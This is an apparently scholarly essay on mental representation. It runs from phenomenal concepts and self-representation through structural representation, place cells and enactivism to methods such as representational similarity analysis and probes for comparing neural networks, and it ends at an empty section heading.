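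Balog says that we have substantial insight into the nature of our experiences, but denies that this insight shows whether they are physical. Someone can be in a state without being able to analyse it into its components. Quotation partly supports her, since people can quote a Hungarian word without knowing what it means. But it also suggests that a representation gives no insight into something merely by containing it. A physicalist can reasonably say that we have less insight into pain than we think, though this gives up some of what made the account attractive.

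### Why physical descriptions seem to leave something out

Once we know how H₂O behaves, it makes little sense to suggest that water is something else that merely accompanies it. But the suggestion that pain merely accompanies brain activity makes sense even to people who reject it. Balog attributes this difference to how phenomenal concepts refer. A phenomenal concept of pain refers to pain by containing it rather than describing it, so even with a complete description of the brain, we couldn't work out by reasoning alone that this concept and a concept of brain activity refer to the same thing.

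Papineau gives another explanation of why the identity seems false. Suppose someone thinks "pain is nociceptive-specific neuronal activity" ("nociceptive" describes nerves that respond to injury). If she uses a phenomenal concept for the first half of the thought, she has a pain or imagines one. The second half involves neither, so it leaves out the feeling. She may then wrongly conclude that the technical term does not refer to the feeling. Thinking about measles does not give anyone measles, but nobody concludes that the thought is about something else.

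In *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, Sundström rejects this explanation. One reason to doubt it is its implication that the intuition should arise only when people think of pain by having or imagining it. Papineau accepts this implication and believes it fits the facts. Yet many people who feel fine and are not picturing any injury still find it odd to be told that pain is neuronal activity. They may be imagining a faint pain without noticing, or remembering how the idea struck them before, but both suggestions are hard to test.

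### Thinking of pain without pain

A patient can truthfully tell her dentist, "I am not in pain." If every thought about pain contained a pain, she could not think this while free of pain. Papineau's 2002 account allowed the thought to contain an imagined pain instead, but this doesn't solve the problem. Papineau credits his colleagues Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon with an objection about Mary, who has left her room and can later think, "I am not now having *that* experience, or imagining it." It seems possible for her to think this and for the thought to be true.

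Papineau changes the story to rule out the possibility that Mary is using one of the scientific concepts she had in the room. In his version, someone shows her a coloured piece of paper without telling her which colour it is. She can still think later that she is not having that experience, but she doesn't know which of her old concepts applies to it.

Balog answers the general objection by limiting her account to direct phenomenal concepts, which people apply to an experience while they are having it. The patient uses an indirect concept, which contains no pain and gets its meaning from its links to direct ones. Papineau gives a similar answer and explains in more detail how the link might work. Someone who has watched a bird in her garden can think "that bird must nest near here" without seeing or picturing it. She has moved what she knows about the bird into a mental file that needs no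 image but still refers to the same bird. Mary can make such a file for her new experience.

This answers the objection well, but it makes containment less important. Most thoughts about pain contain no pain, because they are about pain the thinker is not feeling, such as last week's or somebody else's.

The imagined cases are also weaker than they seem. Imagining a burn does not hurt as a burn does, though Papineau counts an imagined pain as a "version" of the real one. A concept that contains only an imagined burn therefore contains something that resembles its referent but is not identical to it.

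### Containment does not explain reference

Balog points out that a concept can be made of what it refers to without referring to it for that reason. Her example is the concept of an atom, which consists of atoms, as does every other concept in a human brain. Her *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) reports a related objection to her view from Joseph Levine, who argues that the physical presence of something in a thought cannot explain its cognitive presence, that is, why it is present to the thinker.

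Balog's solution is a mental counterpart of quotation marks. She supposes that some operation, probably involving attention, takes an experience and turns it into a concept. What makes the operation a kind of quotation is how people are disposed to reason with its results. Anyone who has such concepts and also has the concept of reference will accept, without needing evidence, thoughts of two kinds:

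- that her reddish experience represents red;
- that her concept of the reddish experience refers to the reddish experience.

The experience has to occur twice in the thought, once inside the concept and once outside it. Balog grants that these must be two tokens of the same type, just as the sentence about "x" needs two tokens of the word. The thinker has to recognise them as the same, which Balog thinks is easy when they occur together.

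She also grants that the contained experience doesn't fully determine what the concept refers to. One experience of scarlet could be part of a concept of scarlet experiences, of dark reddish ones or of reddish ones in general. The concept depends on which other experiences the person would judge to be of the same kind. The tailor's swatch raised the same problem, but the tailors' practice that solved it there can't solve it here.

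Balog's proposal might correctly describe how adults think about their experiences, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of reference because it relies on people who already have the concept of reference. A small child can presumably notice that a pain has come back without having any view about what her concepts refer to. If her concept already refers to the pain, something other than her acceptance of thoughts about what it refers to must explain why.

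### Papineau's revision

By 2006 Papineau had given up the quotational model because he thought the word "experience" in "the experience: ___" caused problems. If people form the general concept of experience by noticing what particular experiences have in common, they must already be able to think about particular experiences, but the formula was supposed to explain that ability. If they take the concept from everyday psychology, it includes the assumption that experiences affect behaviour, so saying that *this* experience has no effects would be a contradiction. That claim may be false, but it doesn't seem contradictory.

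His new account starts with perception. When someone sees an unfamiliar bird, her brain stores a sensory template, a pattern that becomes active again when she sees or imagines the bird. She attaches information to it, and the kind of information determines what she is thinking about. If she sees that the bird is missing a claw and expects the claw to be missing next time, she is thinking about that individual. If she notes that it eats seeds and expects the same of similar birds, she is thinking about the species. If she expects what she is encountering to stop when she shuts her eyes and go fuzzy when she is tired, she is using the template to think about her visual experience.

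On this view, a concept refers to whatever it has the function of gathering information about. Thinking about an experience still involves having or imagining it, because the same template does both jobs, but the thought refers to the experience because of its function. Papineau accepts that a word in some inner language, with no feeling attached, would refer to the experience equally well if it had the same function. We use experiences to think about experiences because they are conveniently present whenever their referents are. Similarly, a shop may show a swatch for convenience, though a colour code would refer to the same red.

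Balog objects that this leaves containment with no direct part in explaining reference, and that is true. But Papineau's revised account explains more with fewer assumptions. It covers individual birds, species and experiences in the same way, allows for people misidentifying what they are thinking about, and doesn't require a thinker to have any opinion about reference. Balog's account is better at explaining why a judgement about a present pain cannot be mistaken, though Papineau can also say that when someone applies the concept to a pain she is having, the pain is there.

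### States that represent a whole they belong to

A map of Paris on the wall of a Paris hotel is part of the city it represents. Here the symbol is part of the referent, the reverse of quotation. Uriah Kriegel, in *Subjective Consciousness* (2009), argues that conscious states have this sort of structure. He wants to explain subjectivity, which is Levine's term in *Cognitive Phenomenology* for the fact that there is anything it is like *for me* to see a colour or feel an itch.

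Kriegel holds that a conscious state represents itself. According to a rival theory, a state is conscious when another state of the same person represents it. But that second state might occur when there is nothing for it to represent, and the person would then seem to be in a pain that did not exist. Kriegel's theory avoids this problem. Arnauld had earlier made the related claim that every perception includes some consciousness of itself.

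Kriegel proposes that a conscious state has two parts. One part represents the other directly and thereby represents the whole, as a painting of the front of a house represents the house. This makes it easier to see how a brain state could represent itself, because although nothing causes itself, one part of a state can affect another.

A state that represents itself risks an endless series. In 1899 Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on English soil, which would have to include a map of itself, which would have to include another, and so on for ever. Kriegel can avoid this because a representation may leave things out. But then the state need not represent all of itself, nor need it be right about the parts it does represent. "This sentence has nine words" is about itself, and it is false. Self-representation therefore guarantees that the thing represented exists, but not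 that the representation is accurate.

A more basic difficulty is that the same sentence represents itself without being conscious. Kriegel replies that sentences get their meaning from the people who use them, whereas mental states do not. That is a real difference, but it is not obvious why a state that represents itself without getting its meaning from anyone would therefore be *for* someone. Giustina (2023), in *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States*, notes that some philosophers, dissatisfied for reasons like this, have replaced representation with acquaintance, a special relation between a subject and her experience. They may be right that representation is not enough, but it is hard to say what acquaintance is, beyond saying that it does what representation could not.

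One can accept the constitutional account without accepting Kriegel's. As Balog points out, accounts of phenomenal concepts concern only how we think about experiences, not what gives experiences their character.

### An older sense of "represent"

Anne Jaap Jacobson thinks that much of this discussion uses "represent" differently from neuroscience. In *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on the Brains blog, she says that philosophers now usually mean that one thing is about another. In an older sense, which she traces to Aristotle, to represent something is to realise, exemplify or copy it. A colour sample represents the paint in her study without being about the study, and a paper can represent her work at its best without being about her work. She reads Aquinas's doctrine of species in this older sense.

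Her evidence comes partly from what neuroscientists say. One had spoken of how we represent sentences, and at a conference she asked him whether he meant brain states *about* the sentences on a page or something like equivalents of those sentences in the head. He firmly chose the equivalents. While writing *Keeping the World in Mind* (2013), she also searched the neuroscientific literature for uses of "represent" and found that she could not restate them in terms of aboutness.

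She also quotes a 2008 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and two colleagues, who reject the idea that a representation replicates its object, since a chair does not fit inside a skull. They describe weaker versions of the idea that neuroscientists generally accept. In one, a visual area of the brain preserves the layout of an image in distorted form. The weakest requires only that properties of neurons, such as firing rates, be related to properties of the object, such as the orientation of a line.

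The passage supports Jacobson less well than the conference story does. A distorted layout might count as a copy, but a firing rate has no orientation, so a neuron that fires fastest for vertical lines does not exemplify verticality. One reader of the post objected that such a relation is only information. A neuron that fired at a medium rate in dim light and a low rate in bright light would still carry information about brightness. In *Regarding representations*, Jacobson (2013) explains the sameness between world and brain as inter-derivability, meaning that one can calculate a description of either from a description of the other. But a coded message and the original are also inter-derivable, even if they share no letters.

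The same reader asked whether copies can be accurate or inaccurate. A toddler's wooden aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular plane than a hobbyist's kit, and such accuracy seems close to having content. Jacobson answered that similarity is too common to amount to content, since otherwise every blade of grass would accurately represent other blades. She added that a person who picks up someone else's anger feels somewhat angry. If the other person was not angry, the feeling is not false, although a belief based on it may be.

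Her point about grass is the same as Newman's and Goodman's, and the reader could answer it by requiring a definite target, as he did for the model planes. Her example of anger is more persuasive, but the reader had a reasonable reply to that too. If the feeling has the function of matching the other person's, we can say it has failed when it doesn't match.

Jacobson acknowledges that a sample can be a sample of indefinitely many things, and that Goodman therefore required a system of symbols to specify which. A brain state that merely copied or exemplified something would have the same problem. People in a tailor's shop know what the swatch is for. A neuroscientist can decide to treat a pattern of firing as a sample of a line's orientation rather than its brightness, but that choice reflects only the neuroscientist's interests unless something in the animal also makes the distinction.

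## After 1989: when a structural match counts as a representation

The way an animal uses the state could make this distinction. If a rat uses the connections among certain neurons to find food, and would get lost if those connections matched the maze less well, then the match matters to the rat and not only to the neuroscientist. From the late 1980s, philosophers of cognitive science developed this idea into a reply to Newman's objection that structural matches are too easy to find.

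### Cummins on error

Robert Cummins began with calculating machines in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). When someone keys in 2 + 3, a calculator passes through physical states and ends in one that we read as 5. If we assign numbers to the states in the right way, the steps between them follow the pattern of addition, and Cummins held that this is why the states represent numbers. Facchin points out in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that on this view a state gets its content from its place among the other states, so it can have almost any physical shape.

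A faulty calculator that gives 6 is a problem for this account. Its states follow the pattern of some function other than addition, so the theory seems to make it a good calculator of that function. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Cummins allowed for error by separating a representation's content from its target. The content is whatever the representation is isomorphic to, and the target is what the system applies it to on a given occasion. A visitor who uses a map of Marseille in Lyon will get lost, but nothing is wrong with the map. Similarly, a chess program may use part of its memory to record the current position. If the arrangement stored there matches a different position, the program has made a mistake, even though the arrangement represents that other position perfectly.

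One odd result is that a map of Marseille can't misrepresent Marseille by itself. If it shows a street that doesn't exist, its content is a slightly different city, and the mistake again lies in applying it to Marseille. This seems harmless as long as something settles the target. Cummins thought the target is settled by the function of the part of the system that uses the representation. The structural match then explains only the content, and an account of error also has to explain the target.

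### Reasoning with a stand-in

Chris Swoyer's "Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning" (1991) asks what a structural match is good for. Suppose *f* assigns each stone in a pile its weight in kilograms. Putting two stones in the same pan of a balance then corresponds to adding their numbers:

f(x together with y) = f(x) + f(y)

Someone who knows that two stones weigh 2 and 3 kilograms can work out that together they will balance a 5-kilogram stone. She represents the weights as numbers, adds them, and applies the result to the stones. Swoyer calls this surrogative reasoning, because the numbers stand in for the stones. If the numbers were from a museum catalogue instead, she couldn't use 2 + 3 = 5 to learn anything about stone number 5.

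His account also shows what is wrong with the match between the soup activations and the towns on the road to Avignon. We had to look up which towns were next to each other to define a relation on the activations that matched the road, so we could not learn anything new about the road from them.

But the person with the stones knows what the numbers stand for, and a brain has no such reader inside it. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie tried to do without one in "Notes Toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation" (2004). They require only a partial match of structure, but the relation among the vehicle's parts must be physical. A physical relation, such as one neuron firing faster than another, can affect what happens next in the brain, whereas a relation that someone defines by listing pairs cannot. It is debatable whether artificial networks meet this requirement, since we calculate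 the distance between two activations from lists of numbers.

### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey holds that a state is a representation only if calling it one explains something that calling it a cause does not. If a doctor told us that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would ask what the word "representations" added to an account of membranes and hormones. Ramsey asks the same question about cognitive science, and *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) sets out this "job description challenge" in detail. Ramsey also expects a representation to be about something, to be capable of misrepresenting it, and to have effects that depend on what it is about. A theory that posits representations must explain all this without assuming an inner interpreter.

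Ramsey thinks many supposed representations don't count as representations. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands, but its job is to turn on the water, just like the handle on an ordinary tap. He calls such states receptors. Fred Dretske had proposed that a receptor becomes a representation if the system recruits it *because* it responds to something. Ramsey's counterexample is a gardener who plants a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench at noon. She relies on the shadow following the sun, but she uses it for shade, not to find out where the sun is.

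A toy car that steers by an S-shaped groove passes his test. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, keeping the car on an S-shaped road. This works because the groove has the same shape as the road, and no one has to look at the groove.

Ramsey believed that artificial neural networks, and the brain as much of neuroscience describes it, contain mostly receptors, and that researchers in these fields were therefore drifting back towards behaviourism without noticing. Several philosophers replied that trained networks contain models as well as receptors. In a network that sorts things into categories, for example, the distances between groups of activations tend to match how similar the categories are.

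A unit's responses in an experiment can be a poor guide to what it does, which is a reason to be cautious about calling it a receptor. Morgan describes an example from 1988, when Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its units responded much like the "edge detectors" in the visual cortex, but the way the rest of the network used them suggested that they helped to measure curvature.

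Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues more boldly that states in brains and in artificial networks both meet Ramsey's description. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible images. No system could memorise the right response to each one. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. But the argument shows only that the system must suit the world in some way. A fish's body suits the water it swims in without containing a model of the water, and a network's wiring could likewise suit the images it receives without containing a model of them.

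### Exploitation in three clauses

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, in a paper of 2017, say more exactly what it takes for a system to exploit a match. Their accounts differ in wording and detail, but they share roughly these three clauses:

1. Relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they stand for.
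2. Processes in the system respond to those relations among the vehicles.
3. The system's success in dealing with those things depends on the match, so that, other things being equal, it does worse when the match is worse.

The second clause rules out relations that we invent afterwards, because nothing in the system responds to them. The third rules out matches that make no difference to how well the system performs. Shea judges success by the tasks the system has the function of carrying out, an idea also found in teleosemantics.

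The standard example is place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some of a rat's hippocampal cells fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes how these cells seem to work with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, to track the animal's position from how far it has moved in each direction.

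In a simple maze, a path leads from the start to a junction, where the left arm is a dead end and the right arm leads to food. When a rat explores the maze, its place cell for the start fires just before its cell for the junction, which strengthens the connection between them. Eventually each cell tends to set off the cells for adjoining places. The relation "tends to set off" among the cells then matches the relation "is next to" among the places, as the first clause requires. The cells' positions in the brain do not match the maze, since, as Poldrack notes, place cells that lie close together need not stand for places that are close together. Under the second clause, this doesn't matter, because activity spreads through the connections, so the connections are what the rest of the brain can respond to.

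Now the rat pauses at the start. Activity runs through the cells for the start, the junction and the left arm, and stops there. Then it runs through the cells for the start, the junction, the right arm and the food, and the rat sets off and turns right. Real rats seem to do something like this. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that before a rat crossed an open arena to a remembered feeding place, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path there, which the rat then tended to follow.

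To test the third clause, we would swap two connections so that activity ran from the left arm to the food. A rat that relied on the match should then turn left and go hungry. Experimenters have made cruder changes:

- In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of activity in which many of these sequences occur. Rats made more mistakes when the correct arm of a maze depended on where they had just been, but not when they only had to return to the centre.
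- In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a mouse's place cells for the spot in a virtual corridor where it usually got a reward. The mouse licked as if it had arrived.

These results are good evidence that the brain uses place cells, but weaker evidence for the third clause, because interrupting a sequence does not give the animal a worse map, and activating the cells for one place tests the cells rather than the relations among them. Richmond also mentions a dispute over whether some of the cells stand for where the animal is or which way it intends to go.

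An ordinary door key is a possible counterexample even to a complete test. The heights of its cuts match the lengths of the pins in the lock, the lock responds to those heights, and the door opens only if the match is good. So the key meets all three clauses, but few people would say it represents the lock. Gładziejewski had earlier added that a structural representation must be able to guide action while its target is not acting on it, and that the system must be able to detect the representation's errors. A key does nothing for its owner until it is in the lock, whereas the rat's sequence helps the rat choose a path it has not yet taken. Ramsey's toy car is then more like the key than like the rat, because the groove works only while the car is moving.

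### Acting without a map

James Gibson argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that animals seldom need inner models, because light already carries the information they need and they can get more by moving. A simple case is judging when an approaching object will arrive. Suppose an object of width *w* is at distance *d* and approaches at speed *v*. It fills an angle of about *w*/*d* in the field of view, and that angle grows at a rate of about *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

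(w/d) ÷ (wv/d²) = d/v

which is the time until the object arrives. For a ball 10 metres away that approaches at 5 metres per second, the answer is 2 seconds, whether it is a tennis ball or a football. David Lee worked out this relation in 1976, building on Gibson's ideas. An animal that responds to the ratio can duck in time without any estimate of the object's size, distance or speed.

Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion by building robots. In "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991), he described robots with layers of simple behaviour. One layer made the robot move away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places it could detect. No layer passed a map to the others. Earlier robots had often stood still for long periods while they updated a model of the room, and the model could be out of date by the time they moved. Brooks recommended using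 the world as its own model, with the robot sensing its surroundings again whenever it needed information.

Gibson and Brooks are probably right about a large part of what animals do, and their examples show that we shouldn't assume a successful system must contain a map. But a system can look again only at things that are present. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent, abstract or do not exist. For example, a person on holiday in Rome can count the windows of her flat in New York. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from Brooks's own laboratory, also supports their point. Toto recorded the landmarks it passed as a network of linked nodes, and found its way to a chosen landmark by letting activity spread from that landmark's node through the links. It had no central model of the kind Brooks disliked, but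 it seems to meet the exploitation condition fairly well.

### Covariation and content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) argues that a state can carry information without having content. Enactivism is the view that minds consist in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Hutto and Myin accept that many internal states covary with things outside, as the number of rings in a tree covaries with its age. But they argue that content can be true or false, and that covariation alone doesn't make anything true or false. A tree that grows an extra ring in a year of odd weather is not mistaken about its age. They conclude that basic perception and action have no content, and that content requires language and shared practices.

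This is a convincing objection to the theory that a state represents whatever it covaries with, and the red wall and the hidden bulb raised much the same difficulty. Defenders of exploitation rely on more than covariation. Shea can say that the rat with swapped connections turns left *because* its map is wrong about where the food is. This explains the rat's failure by a mismatch between its map and the maze, and a correct map explains success in the same way.

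Hutto and Myin's allies answer that a match can help an animal succeed without being true, just as a key can fit a lock without being true of it. Similarly, a heart that pumps badly fails to do its job but doesn't represent anything falsely. I think this is a fair objection to calling every exploited match a representation, but it is less convincing for the planning rat. The rat's sequence of cells concerns one arrangement of places and not another, and the rat can act on that sequence even when the sequence is wrong. If this isn't a case of getting something wrong about the maze, Hutto and Myin need to explain what more is required. Answering that language is required seems to assume the conclusion.

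### Plants with clocks

Morgan objects instead that the structural condition lets in too much. He first denies that receptors and structural representations differ in kind. The activity of a fruit fly's heat-sensitive neurons rises with the temperature, so "more active than" among their states matches "hotter than" among temperatures. If the fly uses this match to avoid heat, its receptors do what a structural representation does, only with less detail. Even a warning light with two states matches a very simple structure.

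His main example is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours found in both animals and plants. The stages of the cycle match the stages of the day, sunlight maintains the match, and the organism relies on it. Some cavefish that evolved in darkness have a clock with a 47-hour period, which does not count as a representation because it matches nothing in their environment.

Experiments on thale cress, a small weed, strengthen the case. At night the plant lives on stored starch, and it seems to set how fast it uses the starch by dividing the amount left by the hours until the expected dawn. When researchers turned off the lights early, the plants used their starch more slowly and still had just enough. On a 28-hour day, the plants ran out of starch about four hours before dawn and grew less well. So the plants do worse when the match is worse, as the third clause predicts.

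Ramsey told Morgan that plant clocks might count as structural representations, since he had never claimed that such representations were distinctively mental. One could also reply that a mental representation must work when cut off from its target, but the weakest version of that requirement would not exclude plant clocks, which keep running for days in constant darkness. A plant apparently cannot, however, run its clock ahead to compare one possible night with another, as a rat may compare two arms of a maze. Morgan's argument therefore does not refute the exploitation condition as an account of a simple kind of representation, but it is a good reason not to treat that kind as a sign of thought.

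### Has anyone observed one?

Facchin argues that the condition is too strict. His opponents hold that structural representations are working parts of the brain, and he replies that, if so, neuroscientists should be able to observe them. He adopts Gładziejewski's conditions and requires each relevant part of the vehicle to correspond to one part of the target. He then looks for a vehicle that meets these requirements.

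A single neuron's response does not structurally match what it represents, because it has no obvious parts that stand for parts of anything. Neuroscientists don't claim, for example, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a line.

Maps in the cortex look more promising, but Facchin doubts that their layout guides behaviour. In the brain's touch area, for example, neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the body. In a 2016 experiment, Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors around the head and connected the sensors to this area, either in an order that matched its layout or in a scrambled order. The rats with scrambled connections learned more slowly but eventually did just as well. Facchin admits that the experiment also changed which sensors fed which neurons. Still, it suggests that position in the tissue is not the relation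 the brain exploits, and defenders of the condition can accept that.

They would rather appeal to connections, as with place cells. Facchin grants that connections affect behaviour, but objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. A map is still usable if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if every dot stands for two cities. The natural reply is that the brain uses many cells together, much as a whole postcode picks out one street even though each of its letters occurs in thousands of other postcodes.

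That moves the match from single cells to whole patterns of activity, which Facchin also argues against. A brain region cannot be in two patterns at once, so the patterns cannot be parts of one map as dots are parts of a street map. And the set of all possible patterns is an abstract object, which cannot cause anything. This argument would apply equally to activation spaces in artificial networks. But it is unclear why the parts of a representation must exist at the same time. When someone gives directions by saying "left, right, left", the words come one after another, and their order matches the order of the turns.

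Facchin also concedes that a match between a whole set of activations and a set of things might determine what each activation represents. This concession matters more for networks than his denial, which is only that the set is itself a map in the brain. His argument is therefore a serious problem for philosophers who want content to be a physical part of a mechanism, but a much smaller one for anyone who only wants to know what an activation is about.

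Facchin thinks the first group must give up either representations or the claim that their explanations describe real mechanisms. Richmond thinks we can explain the success of neuroscience without first defining representation. He imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach. By treating its electrical states as 1s and 0s, she can use what she knows about logic to work out how its parts affect one another. Scholars similarly use the moon's uneven motion to explain a pin that slides in a slot in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device. This seems right about how the word "representation" helps investigators, but it leaves open whether a particular state could be wrong about the world, which is often what we want to know when a system fails.

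### How researchers use the word

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "representation" for different things. In their April 2026 survey of philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is relevant to a system's goals from information in a format the system could use. A state can have one without the other. For instance, the immediate output of the eye carries useful information about which object is in view, but other parts of the brain have to process that output before a simple decoder could extract the information.

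Their scheme has three increasingly strict levels: information, usability and use. A structural match is a matter of format, which belongs to usability, while exploiting the match requires use. So a researcher who finds that distances between activations match distances between cities has not yet shown that the network exploits the match. Showing this requires the kind of intervention researchers have tried on language models since 2022.

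However, a case can fit a stricter level without clearly fitting a looser one. A rat's imagined route is hard to fit into the loosest level, because there may be no current event for the cells to carry information about. It fits the middle level because it could help with a future task. The strictest level excludes a phrase that someone has memorised in a language she does not yet speak, even though the phrase may help her later.

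At a 2024 conference, the team asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers varied widely, but nobody published at a stricter level than they thought at. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the suspicion that some researchers report a decoding result while having something stronger in mind.

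Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asks what machine learning researchers assume about the structures they describe. The paper's categories come from philosophy of science. Structural realists hold that science discovers structures that exist in nature, while structural idealists hold that people impose structures on experience. Eliminative structuralists hold that only structures exist, while non-eliminative structuralists hold that things exist too, but that their position in a structure defines them. Culcu chose five of 27 papers for close analysis and classified three as structural idealist, one as eliminative structuralist, one as non-eliminative structuralist, and none as structural realist.

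We cannot learn much about a whole field from five papers that one person selected, partly because they were easy to follow, and classified alone. The evidence for the main example is also weak. Culcu classifies Zachary Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" as idealist partly because Lipton says that people want interpretations to serve goals they find hard to state formally. That is a claim about why people want explanations of a model, and someone could make it and still believe that the model has discovered a structure in the world. The categories also concern where a structure comes from, so even a much larger study of this kind would not show whether researchers think an activation must resemble what it represents.

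## Structure found in trained networks, and how much of it is chance

A structural match can explain a system's success only if the match is real. This is hard to establish in a trained network, because activations have thousands of entries and researchers can compare them in many ways, so some match will appear by chance whatever the network has learned. The methods for separating real structure from chance grew partly out of a 1990s philosophical dispute about whether two different networks could ever have the same content.

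### Whether two networks can share a content

Paul Churchland held that an activation gets its content from its position among the network's other activations, a view called state space semantics. On this view, the state that a picture of a dog produces represents dogs because it is close to the state for wolves, further from the state for cats and much further from the state for teapots.

Critics objected that it leaves no way to say when two networks have the same concept. One network may have 40 units in its middle layer and another 60, so a position in the first network's space does not pick out a position in the second's. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, describes the further problem that if the content of each point depends on all the others, we can compare only whole spaces, not individual concepts.

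Churchland replied that we need only similarity of content, not identity. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity cannot replace identity. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. If someone's word "dead" means only something like death, we can't say when her statement is true. Similarity also fails when we explain what people and animals do. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very like the same landscape without one, and animals have minds largely to detect such differences. Similar things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one.

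They also raised what they called the collateral information problem, which *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* connects with individuals' different histories. Suppose a dog bit one child and another child grew up with a friendly one. Their states for dogs will presumably lie at different distances from their states for danger. We would like to say that both children are thinking about dogs and believe different things about them, but the distances alone don't separate the meaning from the beliefs.

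Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tested part of the dispute experimentally. In the fuller version of 2000, which Kieval describes, they trained three-layer networks to sort colours into categories. The networks differed in how they encoded the colours and in how many units they had in the middle layer. For each network, they computed the distance between the activations for every pair of colours. With *n* colours there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, however many units the network has, so the lists from any two networks were equally long and they could correlate them, and the correlations were high.

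This method answers the complaint about different numbers of units, and Churchland used it in his defence. It is less effective against the argument about Nixon, because a high correlation is still only a similarity between whole spaces. Two networks could correlate almost perfectly and still differ in how they represent the colours on the border between red and orange. The method also depends on the inputs, which come from outside the networks. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because the same colour had produced both. The inputs therefore determined what each point was a response to, and only the arrangement of the points came from the networks.

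### Correlating two tables of distances

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a model with a brain, because nobody knows which unit of the model to match with which neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a solution that closely follows Laakso and Cottrell's, and the idea of comparing similarities with similarities is also the one Shepard and Chipman had applied to the shapes of US states. It has two steps:

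1. For each system, compute how dissimilar its responses are to every pair of inputs, and put the results in a table.
2. Correlate the two tables.

Suppose network A has two units, network B has three, and both process pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck. A's activations are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). B's are (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 6, 6). The distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries, so the cat and the dog are √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 apart in B.

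| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 3 | 3 |
| dog and truck | 4 | 6 |
| cat and truck | 5 | 9 |

To correlate the columns, we subtract each column's average, 4 for A and 6 for B. This leaves −1, 0, 1 and −3, 0, 3. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 6. We divide this by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, √(2 × 18) = 6. The correlation is 1, the highest possible.

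Yet A's points form a right-angled triangle, while B's lie on a straight line. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because each distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, minus 6, and multiplying by a positive number or subtracting a constant leaves a correlation unchanged.

Three items are also too few to rule out chance. There are six ways to assign the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck" to B's activations. One gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. A random labelling would match A perfectly one time in six.

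Real studies use many more inputs, and usually measure dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two activations. The researchers' choices can still affect what they find. Kieval gives an example from scans of a brain region that helps people recognise objects. The dissimilarity table showed a clear division between faces and bodies when researchers kept only the most responsive points in the scan, but the division almost vanished when they included 10,000 points.

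### Colours, places and the trouble with probes

One of the two tables can also describe the world instead of another system. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard colour space, in which distances roughly reflect how different two colours look to people. Although the models had learned only from text, their activations matched the colour space to a significant degree, and matched it better for warm colours than for cool ones. Further analysis suggested that how well they matched depended partly on how people use colour words in sentences.

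In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to study time as well as place. They estimated when historical figures had died, when songs, films and books had come out, and when newspaper headlines had appeared. Unlike a comparison of two tables, a probe must be fitted to the right answers, so it can match them by chance. A linear probe for activations with 8,192 entries has 8,192 adjustable weights, and it can normally reproduce any latitudes for that many places, even random ones. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tested their probes on places they had not used in the fitting. The predictions got worse when they left out whole countries or regions, so the probes seem to have relied partly on the known coordinates of nearby places.

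John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can succeed through its own learning, even on new sentences. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "horse" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. Because the labels are random, a language model would not have learned to encode them. A probe that gets them right must have memorised each word's label, which it can do because the word can usually be identified from its activation.

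Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes with an extra layer did nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so their success was weak evidence about the model. Linear probes were much more selective. The place probes are linear and were tested on new names, so they can't have just memorised the answers. But place names share parts, such as "-ville" or "San", which is presumably why spelling accounts for so much of the probes' raw score.

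### A chance level well above zero

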